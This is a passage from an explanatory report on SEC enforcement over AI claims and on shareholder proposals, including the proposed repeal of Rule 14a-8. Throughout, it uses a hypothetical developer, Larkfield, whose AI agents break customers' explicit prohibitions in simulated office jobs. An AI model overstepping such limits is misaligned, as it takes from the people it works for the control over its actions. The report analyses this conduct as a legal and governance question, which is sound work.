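In June 2024 SEC staff said that when they review statements about AI, they consider whether a company has described its own risks and whether it has a reasonable basis for its claims about AI's prospects (EconoTimes, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*, 2026). A generic warning such as "AI algorithms may be flawed" would be an obvious one for them to ask about, but there appears to be no public comment letter that asks a large developer about dangerous behaviour in one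 of its models.

The letters about Anthropic's prospectus could be the most interesting, because they may show whether SEC staff asked for the text on AI safety that Anthropic added after first making the document public. The SEC is unlikely to publish the letters before mid-December 2026, because the shares began trading on 19 November.

When staff suspect a violation, they can refer the company to the Division of Enforcement. The division also gets leads from the press, from SEC inspections of investment firms and from tips. The SEC (2026) counted a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

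Investigators can obtain subpoena power through a formal order. If they plan to recommend charges, they usually send the company a Wells notice, which describes the proposed charges and invites a reply. The commissioners then vote on whether to bring the case. Most companies settle without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. A company that refuses to settle goes before a federal judge, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Jarkesy*, anyone facing a civil penalty for securities fraud can insist on a jury.

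SEC investigations are confidential, and many end without charges. In fiscal 2025 the agency filed 456 enforcement actions and closed another 1,095 matters after looking into possible violations. If one of those matters concerned an AI developer, the public would probably learn of it only from the company or a leak, as happened in 2024 with the SEC's inquiry into OpenAI.

### The AI washing cases

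AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims to investors about a company's AI. The main cases are these.

| Case | The claim | The truth, according to the SEC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would do well | It did not have the AI it described | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
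| Joonko, June 2024 | Its AI recruitment service had many customers and growing revenue | The founder lied about both | Civil and criminal fraud charges against the founder |
| Kubient, September 2024 | Its AI had analysed hundreds of millions of rows of data to detect advertising fraud | It had analysed no actual data | Prison sentence of a year and a day for the former chief executive |
| Presto, January 2025 | Its voice AI eliminated human order taking at drive-through restaurants | People in the Philippines and India processed most of the orders | Order to stop; no penalty |
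| Nate, April 2025 | Its AI completed online purchases without human help | Call-centre workers made the purchases | Civil and criminal fraud charges against the founder, still pending in June 2026 |
| GenesisAI, August 2026 | Its marketplace for AI products would earn up to $250 million by 2024 and had a waiting list | The forecasts had no reasonable basis and the list did not exist | $50,000 penalty for the founder, who also repays $50,000 plus interest |

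The SEC (2024) announced settlements on the same day with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over their claims that they used AI. O'Melveny's *SEC Targets “AI Washing” in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers* explains that Delphia admitted in a 2021 SEC inspection that it did not have the algorithm it claimed to use, corrected some of its statements, and then made false ones again.

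The SEC (2024) alleged that Joonko's founder raised at least $21 million. PYMNTS's *SEC, US Attorney Charge Joonko Founder Ilit Raz With Fraud* reports that she allegedly produced false bank statements and forged contracts when an investor became suspicious. The alleged conduct was ordinary fraud at a company that happened to sell AI.

The Presto case is the closest to a hidden safety problem, because the company's own executives had objected in writing. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version of Presto's software could not process any order without a person, and a later version still needed one about 70% of the time. Presto told investors that "non-intervention" rates exceeded 95%, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff, leaving out those by workers abroad.

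In October 2022 a senior executive at Presto warned colleagues not to quote an "automation rate" to customers, because it implied that nobody was supervising the software. Three months later another senior executive complained that Presto was not telling investors that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto did not explain the human workers' role in detail until late 2023, after it learned of the SEC's investigation.

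The SEC also found that Presto lacked proper disclosure controls, the procedures that are meant to get important information to the people who write a company's filings. The D&O Diary cites a legal blogger who was "pretty sure" that this was the first AI washing action against a company that files regular reports with the SEC.

Nate was a private company, but its founder, Albert Saniger, faces charges under Rule 10b-5. He allegedly claimed a success rate of 93% to 97% when the rate of automation was "effectively zero". Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) calls the case the first on AI disclosure to head towards a trial instead of a settlement. Saniger has pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges. If either the civil or the criminal case reaches a verdict, a court will have tested the theory that misleading claims about AI can be securities fraud, which has so far led mostly to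 settlements.

In *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the SEC alleges only negligence, which shows how useful this lower standard of fault can be. GenesisAI had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people.

In several other cases from 2026, claims about AI served mainly to lure investors. In May the SEC accused a Texas man of taking millions of dollars for an AI trading bot that was really a Ponzi scheme (Corso, *SEC Says AI Crypto Trading Bot Was $12M Ponzi Scheme*, 2026). In September it took action over fake AI trading schemes that spread through WhatsApp and cost hundreds of people more than $15 million, according to Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026).

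The Justice Department brought a larger corporate case in April 2026, against executives of iLearningEngines, which sold AI training software. Prosecutors called the company's customers and revenues the "truly artificial part" of the story, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026).

All these cases involve invented or inflated success. Quinn Emanuel traces the pattern back to Theranos, the blood-testing company whose machine could run only a few of the tests the company advertised. Larkfield has nearly the opposite problem, since its agents do things customers have told them not to. The same law on false statements applies, but the SEC would have a harder case to explain because Larkfield's investors own part of a company with a real and probably very profitable product, while Nate's investors paid for technology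 that did not exist.

### The unit created in February 2025

On 20 February 2025 the SEC set up the Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, with about 30 lawyers and fraud specialists. According to *SEC Launches Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit Aimed at Safeguarding Investors* (Graham, Rubin and colleagues, 2025), it replaced a crypto and cybersecurity unit that had about 50. The SEC (2025) put fraud that uses AI first among the new unit's priorities. The priorities also include fraudulent disclosures about cybersecurity by listed companies, but nothing equivalent on AI safety.

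The unit has produced little visible work on AI. In its results for fiscal 2025, the SEC highlighted three cases involving emerging technologies, and only the one against Nate's founder concerned claims about AI. Vedder Price's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* credits all three to the unit, but the SEC credits the Enforcement Division as a whole. The SEC's Miami office conducted the GenesisAI investigation.

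SEC enforcement has shrunk overall. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) shows total actions falling from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026. The enforcement division has lost hundreds of employees in two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. SEC leaders say they do not measure success by the number of cases, and WilmerHale expects a new data office to help investigators spot anomalies earlier. But the staff losses probably leave fewer investigators with time to learn how a developer tests its models.

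David Woodcock, who became the SEC's enforcement director in May 2026, said in October that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. He wanted investors to "know what they're getting into" (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). His remark could cover a dangerous model, but he made it amid fears of an AI bubble and of circular deals, in which AI companies invest in one another and buy one another's products. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that Woodcock's lawyers are looking for people who use AI to deceive social media users and for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, neither of which clearly describes a developer that hides a bad test result.

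### Whether the SEC could bring a safety case

The SEC does not appear to have ever charged a company for claiming that its AI was safe. It has charged companies over claims about the safety of other things, and the Boeing case is a close parallel. After a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, an internal Boeing review concluded that the plane's flight control software posed a continuing safety issue. In a press release that November, Boeing called the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's charges, and its former chief executive paid $1 million. The SEC found that they had been negligent, which did not require proof that they intended to deceive anyone.

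An AI developer would be in a similar position to Boeing if it publicly described a model as safe after its own testers had found a dangerous flaw. But the SEC acted against Boeing after 346 people had died, and it is much less clear that the agency would act on a test result alone.

The SEC has also acted against a company for describing a known problem as hypothetical, in a case that involved no deaths. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million over the Cambridge Analytica affair, which also led to the investors' lawsuit. Like the investors, the SEC objected to Facebook's risk warnings, which it said had been misleading for more than two years. It also alleged that Facebook had no procedure for telling the people responsible for its filings what staff found when they investigated such problems.

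The second allegation could be more useful for AI safety. A duty to maintain disclosure controls gives executives less freedom to stay ignorant of bad test results, because a company can violate it by having no process for passing those results from testers to lawyers. But the duty covers only information that SEC rules require companies to disclose, so a company with such a process could still decide that a result was immaterial and not disclose it.

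Facebook settled, so no judge ruled on the SEC's theory in that case. In SolarWinds, a judge did rule, on claims about a document that was not an SEC filing.

SolarWinds makes software for managing computer networks. Hackers working for Russia hid malicious code in an update that thousands of customers installed, and the attack became public in December 2020. The SEC sued the company and its head of security in October 2023. Much of the case concerned a "security statement" on SolarWinds' website, in which the company claimed to limit employees' access to its systems and enforce strong passwords. According to the SEC, SolarWinds had given employees administrator rights that they did not need, and the password for one server was "solarwinds123".

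In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims over the security statement proceed. The statement was written for customers, but investors could read it too, so it was part of the total mix of information. He considered it material because SolarWinds sold software to customers for whom security was vital. He dismissed the claims over the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts, which, unlike the security statement, he found too vague for investors to rely on. He also found its risk-factor warnings adequate.

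The SEC dropped the entire SolarWinds case in November 2025, before a jury heard the surviving claims, and said that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. In October 2024, it had fined Unisys, a technology company, $4 million for describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of actual intrusions. Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented from that action. Their dissent was an early sign of where the SEC's leadership stood, as both were still in office when it dropped SolarWinds.

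### A safety framework that a developer does not follow

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they test their models and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. Like SolarWinds' security statement, a framework is usually posted on the company's website and written more for customers and governments than for investors.

Suppose Larkfield's framework says that independent experts test every model before release, promises to suspend any agent that breaks explicit prohibitions in more than one in 10,000 jobs, and declares that safety comes before profit. In fact, no independent expert tested the current model. Retraining reduced its failures in Larkfield's simulated offices from 40 in 10,000 jobs to 10, which is still above the limit, but Larkfield keeps selling it.

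Under Engelmayer's reasoning, the sentence about independent experts creates the most legal risk for Larkfield. It describes a current practice, and company records would show that it is false. Customers considering whether to let the agents work unsupervised would care whether it was true, so investors probably would too. The declaration about profit is the kind of vague statement that courts ignore.

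The promise to suspend sales is harder to treat as fraud, because breaking a promise is not fraud if the company meant to keep it when it made it. But if Larkfield's executives decide to keep selling the model whatever the failure rate, and leave the promise on the website, they are telling readers something they know is untrue.

Larkfield could also argue that it hasn't reached its own threshold. Even if the true failure rate were exactly one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 jobs would produce at least one failure about 10% of the time, so a single failure is fairly good evidence that the rate is too high, but not proof. Larkfield could run more tests to find out, and choosing not to would look bad to a jury.

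A developer can most easily avoid a fraud claim by changing its framework. If Larkfield openly raises its limit to one in 100 before it continues selling, it has weakened its safety policy without misleading anyone. It is also hard to bring a fraud case over a public breach. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing the model card that reported its safety tests, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused it of violating an international pledge. But anyone could see that the card was missing. The SolarWinds precedent is useful mainly against a developer that secretly departs from its framework, and outsiders would usually need a whistleblower or an investigation to discover that.

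### Whether liability would make developers publish less

One objection to such cases is that they would punish openness. SolarWinds could have avoided the claims that the court let proceed by never publishing a security statement. Security executives and former officials who supported the company in court warned that the SEC's approach would discourage frank communication about weaknesses. AI developers could withdraw even more, because much of what the public knows about dangerous behaviour in their models comes from system cards and blog posts.

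Research on financial disclosure is mixed on whether lawsuits lead companies to disclose more or less. *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies published less after investors had sued them over their disclosures. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) found that companies issued more earnings forecasts after legal changes that made such lawsuits more likely, and fewer after changes that made them less likely. A likely reason is that warning investors early about bad news is one way to avoid being sued. Investors expect financial information, so these studies are only a rough guide to whether companies would disclose safety tests, which few shareholders would miss.

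The evidence from AI companies is limited, but it does not support the strongest form of the worry that SEC action discourages disclosure. Presto disclosed more after the SEC began investigating it. Anthropic published its accounts of the break-ins in the months before its IPO, when it had good reason to think about liability, though it also had a reputation for openness to protect, so other developers might behave differently. Google's model card was late even though the SEC had never brought a case about AI safety.

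Developers also have reasons to keep publishing. SolarWinds used its security statement to answer customers' questions, and businesses that hand their work to AI agents will have questions too. Some states require large developers to publish a safety framework.

SEC enforcement is more likely to make developers' safety statements vague than to stop developers from making them. A cautious lawyer would change "independent experts test every model" to "we seek outside input where appropriate", which nobody could prove false. The public loses little if the original sentence was untrue, but an honest developer might make the same change to be safe. The SEC could reduce this risk by charging companies only for misstating what they do, and not for publishing honest test results that later turn out to be wrong. Developers currently have little reason to fear SEC action over their safety claims, so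 if their frameworks become vaguer in 2027, enforcement probably won't be the reason.

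## How a shareholder proposal gets on the ballot, and the SEC's plan to repeal the rule

Shareholders can ask a company about safety without alleging fraud or waiting for the share price to fall. Rule 14a-8 requires a listed company to include qualifying requests in its proxy statement for a vote. Nearly all such requests are advisory, so the board may ignore one that passes. The rule dates from 1942. The SEC proposed to repeal it in September 2026 and had not made a final decision by early December.

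### Filing a request at Larkfield

Suppose a retired teacher reads the October 2026 newspaper story about Larkfield, whose model broke explicit prohibitions in simulated office jobs. She wants the company to publish a yearly report on how it tests its agents and what it finds.

To file a proposal, the teacher must have held at least $2,000 of the company's voting shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), a guide written for members of Congress. She qualifies because she has owned $3,000 of Larkfield stock since 2021. She must also send proof of her holdings, promise to keep the shares until the meeting, and offer specific times when she could discuss the request with the company. She may file only one proposal per meeting, and the request and her argument for it may not exceed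 500 words together.

The company must receive the proposal at least 120 days before the anniversary of its last proxy statement. Larkfield sent its last one on 10 April 2026, so her deadline is 11 December. If the newspaper had published its story on 18 December, she would have missed the deadline and had to wait for the annual meeting in spring 2028, and by then Larkfield would probably have replaced the model.

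Larkfield has 14 days to point out any defect in her paperwork, and she then has 14 days to fix it. If the company wants to leave the proposal out for another reason, it must file an explanation with the SEC at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement. If the proxy statement is due on 10 April again, the SEC must receive the explanation by 20 January 2027.

Larkfield may prefer to negotiate. In 2021, a record year, shareholders withdrew 49% of environmental and social proposals before the vote, often because the company had agreed to do something in return. A settlement might get the teacher a report, which an advisory vote cannot guarantee. But the terms are often private, so other people may never learn what she obtained.

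If she persists, Larkfield will print her request, probably next to a statement urging shareholders to reject it. That statement could itself be useful. Under *Macquarie*, a company can escape some private lawsuits by saying nothing about a problem, but it is hard to oppose a safety report without saying something about safety. SEC Rule 14a-9 forbids materially misleading statements in proxy materials. If Larkfield tells shareholders that its testing already ensures agents respect customers' limits, and omits the four failures, it takes a legal risk that it could have avoided by staying silent if she had not made the request.

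The teacher or her representative must then present the proposal at the meeting. If neither turns up and they have no good excuse, Larkfield can exclude her proposals for the next two calendar years.

### The support needed to try again

A proposal needs no minimum support the first time. After that, the company can exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject if the latest vote took place within the past three calendar years and fell short of a threshold. The threshold is 5% of the votes cast if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years, 15% if they have voted twice, and 25% if they have voted three times or more. If a proposal won 10% in its first year and 14% in its second, the company could exclude it for about the next three years, even though its support was growing.

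The thresholds are harder to meet at companies with dual-class shares, where some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others. If Larkfield's founders had 60% of the votes and opposed the request, the third attempt would need 25 of the remaining 40 percentage points, or 62.5% of everybody else's votes, to be sure of a fourth.

### Grounds for exclusion

The rule lists 13 substantive grounds on which a company may leave out a proposal. Besides low support in earlier years, these are the ones a request for an AI safety report is most likely to face.

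| Ground | What a developer could argue | How strong the argument is |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | Testing products is management's job | Often the most serious obstacle |
| Already substantially implemented | Its system cards already report its tests | Strong if the cards achieve the request's main aim, even if the details differ |
| Not relevant to the company | AI agents account for under 5% of its assets, earnings and sales | Hopeless for Larkfield, better for a large company with many businesses |
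| False or too vague | Nobody could tell what "unsafe" means | Weak if the shareholder drafts carefully |
| Duplicates another proposal | Someone else filed a similar request earlier | Strong, but the company must print the earlier one |
| Improper under state law | Shareholders have no right to make advisory requests | Unsettled |

A developer that publishes detailed system cards may find it easier to exclude a request for more disclosure. That is reasonable if the cards contain what the shareholder wants to know, but a card might describe the tests at length and leave out an embarrassing result. Larkfield could still argue that such a card meets the "essential objective" of the teacher's request, and she may not know enough to dispute the claim.

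### The ordinary business exclusion

Companies have long relied on the ordinary business exclusion more than on most other grounds for omitting a proposal. It covers proposals about a company's "ordinary business operations", on the theory that state law leaves daily management to the board and that shareholders cannot sensibly make decisions such as choosing suppliers at an annual meeting.

To decide this, the SEC has looked at both a proposal's subject and its level of detail. Hiring, production and the choice of suppliers are ordinary business, but a proposal about them can still go on the ballot if it raises a social policy issue significant enough to "transcend" day-to-day business. In 1976 the SEC gave the example of a proposal that a company not build a nuclear power plant. Choosing how to generate electricity is ordinary business for a power company, but the safety and economic questions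 around nuclear power were too important to leave off the ballot.

AI safety seems to fit that example well. The SEC's staff, who have never had a fixed list of significant issues, appear to have looked at press coverage, public debate and new legislation. By 2026 there was plenty of all three about dangerous AI models.

A company can still omit an overly detailed proposal on an important subject, because the exclusion also covers attempts to "micromanage" the company. In 1992 a federal appeals court let DuPont omit a request to stop making chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damage the ozone layer, one year earlier than the company planned. The court seems to have accepted that the gases were a significant issue, but DuPont had already decided to phase them out and the shareholders were disputing the schedule.

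The teacher therefore has a reasonable chance of getting her proposal on the ballot if she asks Larkfield to report on how it tests its agents for unauthorised actions, because that leaves the method to management. If she asks for the failure rate in the 1,000-job test every quarter, and for Larkfield to stop selling any model that fails more than once in 10,000 jobs, Larkfield can call that micromanagement. But the detailed request is much more likely to reveal a known safety problem. Larkfield could answer the general request by describing its commitment to testing, without mentioning the four failures.

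In 1970 an appeals court noticed a version of this difficulty when it considered a shareholder proposal that Dow Chemical stop making napalm, which the US military was using in Vietnam. The court worried that companies could exclude "practically any" proposal as either too specific or too general. The SEC has since narrowed the objection that a proposal is too general, but shareholders still face pressure to keep their requests general.

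A 2015 decision could cause particular trouble for developers' shareholders. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, let Walmart omit a proposal aimed at its sale of guns. The judges accepted that the issue was significant, but held that it did not transcend Walmart's ordinary business, because choosing products is "the essence of a retailer's business". A developer could say much the same about deciding which models to release. SEC staff declined to adopt the court's test, but their position matters less now that companies have to take these disputes to court instead of asking the staff to settle them.

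### Apple, Disney and the guidance of February 2025

For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal usually asked SEC staff for a no-action letter, in which the staff stated that they would not recommend enforcement action if the company left the proposal out. The letters were not binding, and only a court could decide whether an exclusion was lawful, but most companies and shareholders accepted the staff's answer.

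On 3 January 2024, SEC staff refused to give such letters to Apple and Disney. Investment funds linked to the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, had asked both companies to report on their use of AI and any ethical guidelines they had adopted. According to Governance Intelligence, the funds also wanted Disney to explain its board's role in overseeing AI. The Star's *US regulator denies Apple, Disney bids to skip votes on AI* (2024) reported that both companies argued the ordinary business exclusion covered their choice of technologies. The staff replied that the proposals went beyond ordinary business and did not seek to micromanage the companies.

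Tonkovic (2024) describes the two rulings as separate letters on similar requests, so the staff had at least treated AI consistently. But the requests were about how an entertainment company and a phone maker used AI, and the AFL-CIO's concerns included the consent and pay of creative workers. Neither request covered what a developer knew about dangerous behaviour in its own models. The letters contained almost no reasoning, so it is hard to say how far they would have protected a request like the teacher's.

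The letters came while SEC staff were following 2021 guidance that favoured such proposals. It told them to consider an issue's importance to society rather than its connection to the particular company. In February 2025, after President Trump returned to office and the SEC's leadership changed, the staff withdrew that guidance. They went back to asking whether an issue was significant to the company receiving the proposal, and took a stricter view of micromanagement.

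They also made it easier for companies to exclude proposals as irrelevant. In 1985 a court had ordered Iroquois Brands, a food company, to print a shareholder's request for a study of whether its French supplier made pâté in a way that caused animals undue suffering. Pâté had brought in only $79,000 of the company's $141 million in revenue, but the court thought the ethical question was significant enough to justify including the proposal. The 2025 guidance moved away from that approach and towards requiring shareholders to show why an issue matters to the company when this isn't obvious.

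For Larkfield, which sells little except AI, the new guidance might change only how the teacher words her request. Amazon's shareholders would have to prove more. The stricter standard on micromanagement applies to proposals at both companies.

### Atkins's Delaware argument

In October 2025 Atkins raised a more basic objection, suggesting that shareholders of Delaware companies may have no right to make advisory proposals. By some estimates, about 98% of proposals in a typical year are advisory, and about 65% of the companies in the S&P 500 had Delaware charters in 2024.

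Rule 14a-8 lets a company exclude a proposal that is not a "proper subject" for shareholders under its home state's law. Delaware's statute allows "any other proper business" at an annual meeting but does not define the phrase, and the state's courts have hardly discussed it. Atkins relied on a law review article by a Delaware lawyer, who argued that this lack of guidance counts against an inherent right to make advisory requests, because Delaware law gives boards the power to manage. Atkins said that this argument should prevail for a company whose lawyers support it in a formal opinion, and that he had "high confidence" that SEC staff would agree.

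Opponents cite the SEC's note to the rule, in which the agency says it will assume an advisory proposal is proper "unless the company demonstrates otherwise". *Rule 14a-8 Permits Precatory Proposals* (2026), a scholar's post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that the rule's current language and a proper reading of Delaware law both protect such proposals. Other defenders point to a Delaware provision that gives shareholders powers "incidental" to those the statute grants expressly. They argue that if shareholders can elect and remove directors, they can also tell the directors what they think.

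This seems the more natural reading. An advisory vote takes no decision away from the board, so it seems unlikely to interfere with the board's power to manage. But the Delaware Supreme Court has not ruled on the question, and companies could cite the opposing argument in the meantime.

### The 2026 season

In November 2025 SEC staff announced that they would stop giving substantive answers to most no-action requests for the coming season of annual meetings. They cited the backlog from a long government shutdown and the large body of existing guidance. They would still consider the argument Atkins had just encouraged, that a proposal was improper under state law. A company excluding a proposal on other grounds could declare that it had a "reasonable basis" and get a letter saying that the staff did not object, without the staff checking whether the basis was sound.

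A group of investors and their advocates criticized this system in a petition to the SEC. Lewis, Rothstein and colleagues point out in *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* that the rule places the burden of proof on the company, but staff issued the new letters on the company's word and ignored the shareholder's reply. Some companies received letters for excluding proposals on political spending, although staff had refused such requests for years.

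Both sides can cite the season's figures. *Shareholder Proposal Developments During The 2026 Proxy Season* (Briggs, Ising and colleagues, 2026), a review by the law firm Gibson Dunn, reports that companies made far fewer attempts to exclude proposals, but the share of proposals they excluded rose slightly. Shareholders submitted fewer proposals for the second year running. Governance proposals increased, while social proposals fell by roughly a third or more.

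Amazon is an example of how the new system could work at an AI developer. It sought to exclude seven proposals, and none reached a vote. The exclusions may all have been justified, but SEC staff were no longer examining the company's reasons.

Shareholders filed six lawsuits over exclusions, and Atkins took the low number as a good sign. Katz, Tetelbaum and Braswell report in *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* that he saw no sign of "the chaos that many feared" and compared the staff's withdrawal to taking the training wheels off a bicycle. But Lewis and colleagues say that companies judged which shareholders could afford to sue, and excluded proposals from those who probably could not. If that is right, six lawsuits are a poor measure of how many shareholders had a good case, because someone with $3,000 in shares would not hire lawyers to seek an emergency order against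 a large company.

The same petition says that the change put proposals about AI at a particular disadvantage, because the staff had issued no guidance on the subject that companies and shareholders could apply for themselves. This is plausible, since there are decades of staff letters on takeover defences and executive pay but few on AI, and staff wrote the best-known AI letters under guidance they have since withdrawn. But the petitioners want to keep the rule, and they acknowledge that some companies, fearing a lawsuit, printed proposals they could have excluded.

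On 14 August 2026 the SEC staff stopped issuing the no-objection letters and also stopped responding to the state-law argument, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (2026). A company must still send the SEC its reasons for excluding a proposal 80 days in advance, but the staff will no longer tell it whether those reasons are valid.

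### The proposal of 16 September 2026

A month later the SEC proposed to repeal the entire rule. Companies would no longer have a federal duty to print shareholders' proposals. State law and each company's governing documents would determine what shareholders could put to a vote.

The SEC (2026) argues mainly that it never had the authority to adopt the rule. Section 14(a) of the 1934 Act lets it regulate how companies and others solicit proxies. In the SEC's view, this does not include deciding which subjects shareholders may vote on, which is a matter of state corporate law. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8*, Atkins (2026) adds that higher ownership thresholds or a clearer ordinary business test would not solve the problem, since the SEC would still be making judgments that the states should make. The SEC also gives policy reasons, including that the federal rule may have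 discouraged states from writing their own.

The argument about authority has some force. No state's law contains the $2,000 threshold or the 13 exclusions in this form, and a federal agency has in effect written a small code of corporate law. But the rule began as something closer to disclosure. In the late 1930s the SEC reasoned that a company misled its shareholders if it asked for their proxies without mentioning a proposal it knew someone would raise at the meeting. That idea fits comfortably within a power to regulate proxy solicitation and could support a simpler rule than the present one.

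Precedent mostly favours the investors. In 1947 the Third Circuit upheld the SEC's authority to issue the rule, and the SEC repeatedly affirmed that authority when it amended the rule in later decades. In 1996 Congress ordered the SEC to study whether shareholders could get proposals on social issues into proxy statements, which suggests that Congress did not think the whole system unlawful. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have repealed the rule. This suggests that the House thought the SEC had the power to issue it, although legislators sometimes pass such bills to settle a legal argument.

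The two sides also disagree about costs. In *Lobby Day*, a set of talking points, longtime shareholder activist McRitchie (2026) reports that the SEC estimates repeal would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, but puts no dollar value on the benefits of keeping the rule. McRitchie cites research associating the passage of a governance proposal with a 1.3% gain in share price beyond what the market would predict. If that figure is right, a single successful proposal at a large company would be worth far more than the rule costs all companies in a year.

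Applying that figure to AI safety would be a mistake, because the research covers proposals on matters such as how companies elect directors, and a report on dangerous models might well lower the share price by revealing bad news. Lewis and colleagues make the better argument for keeping the rule, which is that managers have reasons to hide long-term risks and a proposal forces them to discuss one in front of all their investors. On the other side, $49,000 is trivial for any of the listed AI developers, but smaller companies have a fairer complaint about it.

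Atkins also complains about who uses the rule. He said that one person was responsible for about 41% of the proposals that shareholders voted on in the 2026 season, and that only 8% of that person's proposals won a majority. He called this the "tyranny of the minority". That phrase overstates the minority's power, since the votes are advisory and the minority usually loses them. Limiting how many proposals one person may file across all companies would address the problem more directly than repeal, though Atkins would presumably reply that the SEC should not set such a limit.

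A deeper objection to proposals on social issues is that their sponsors may want companies to give up profit for other people's benefit. Diversified investors can reply that they would bear part of the damage from a dangerous product through their other shares, which is probably the best financial argument for an index fund to support AI safety proposals. But in 2024 a Delaware court held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company, not as owners of a diversified portfolio. A board could publish a safety report because it expected to gain customers' trust, but it would have a weaker legal justification if it said it was sacrificing the company's profits to protect its shareholders' other investments.

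### Where the proposal stands

The comment period closed on 20 November 2026. McRitchie says a final vote could come before most companies hold their 2027 meetings, and he wants Congress to hold hearings first. He also asks that the current rule keep applying to proposals already submitted. Otherwise, the teacher could meet her 11 December deadline and find in April that Larkfield no longer has to print her request.

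Opponents would probably sue if the SEC adopted the repeal, and experts interviewed for *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) said litigation could delay it. Challengers would have to do more than show that the SEC has authority over shareholder proposals, because the SEC has also given policy reasons that might justify repeal on their own. Congress could also overturn the repeal by resolution, but the president would have to sign it, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC to consider revising or rescinding the shareholder proposal rule.

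### What would remain

If the SEC repealed the rule, shareholders could still try to raise proposals at the meeting itself, known as floor proposals. They would have to follow state law and the notice requirements in the company's bylaws. But because most shareholders vote by proxy, a proposal that isn't on the company's proxy card has little chance unless its sponsors send out their own card, which is expensive.

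Well-funded shareholders can sometimes force a proposal onto the company's proxy card by sending out their own proxy materials. In 2024 the AFL-CIO and the mineworkers' union brought five advisory proposals at Warrior Met Coal without using Rule 14a-8. Ising, Mueller and colleagues explain in *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* that the unions sent their materials to holders of at least half the company's stock. Under the existing Rule 14a-4(c), the company then had to list the proposals on its own card if it wanted to vote its shareholders' proxies on them.

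The SEC's proposal would largely remove that pressure. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026), a company could leave a floor proposal off its card and still vote its shareholders' proxies against it. The company would have to describe the proposal briefly in the proxy statement, say how it planned to vote, and put a box on the card that shareholders could tick to stop it from voting their shares. One box could cover any number of floor proposals.

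Suppose a pension fund takes up the teacher's request and sends out its own card. Shareholders with 10% of Larkfield's votes return that card in favour. The other 90% return Larkfield's card, and one in ten of them ticks the box, which only keeps their votes from counting against the request. Larkfield can then vote the remaining 81% against the request, which loses by 81 to 10. Perhaps half of the people who used Larkfield's card would have supported the request if the card had listed it, but the result would not show this.

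Atkins says the amendment gives companies more flexibility and shareholders "more agency". It does give them a way to opt out that they currently lack. But a vote on an AI safety report is useful mainly because the board and the public learn from it how many investors are worried, and under the amended rule the vote would no longer be a reliable measure of that.

If Delaware's courts accepted the argument Atkins made in 2025, a board might also be able to refuse advisory proposals made from the floor. Shareholders could then try to pass a binding bylaw requiring the company to print advisory proposals. In 2008 the Delaware Supreme Court held that shareholders may adopt bylaws about how a company makes decisions, but not ones that dictate the decisions themselves. A bylaw on printing proposals looks permissible under that test, but one ordering Larkfield to publish its test results could easily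 fail it. Without Rule 14a-8, however, someone would have to pay for the campaign to pass the bylaw.

Companies could also write their own rules for printing proposals. Ising and colleagues, who advise companies on such matters, call this "proposal access" and suggest objective conditions, including significant ownership requirements. Those conditions would be easier to apply than the ordinary business exclusion, but they would shut out the teacher and most other individuals. Boards can often change bylaws without a shareholder vote, and states may restrict shareholders' rights to attract companies. Texas already lets companies require shareholders who submit proposals to hold $1 million or 3% of the voting shares.

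CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Time to Rethink and Revitalize Shareholder Proposals*, which supports repeal, predicts that proposals would survive because the SEC's antifraud rule would still require companies to disclose them, much as the SEC thought in the 1930s. Meanwhile, it predicts, states and companies would experiment with better filters. That could work eventually, but courts would need years to settle what the antifraud rule requires, and shareholders would have to bring the test cases.

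Microsoft, by contrast, has agreed with the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that files shareholder proposals, to keep shareholders' proposal rights through 2027. Until then, investors could still put questions about AI to a vote at Microsoft even if the SEC repealed the rule. The deal also suggests that support for these rights extends beyond unions and environmental groups. But it covers only one developer, and it will expire long before the courts have decided what should replace the rule.

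## AI resolutions at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta: requests, votes and results

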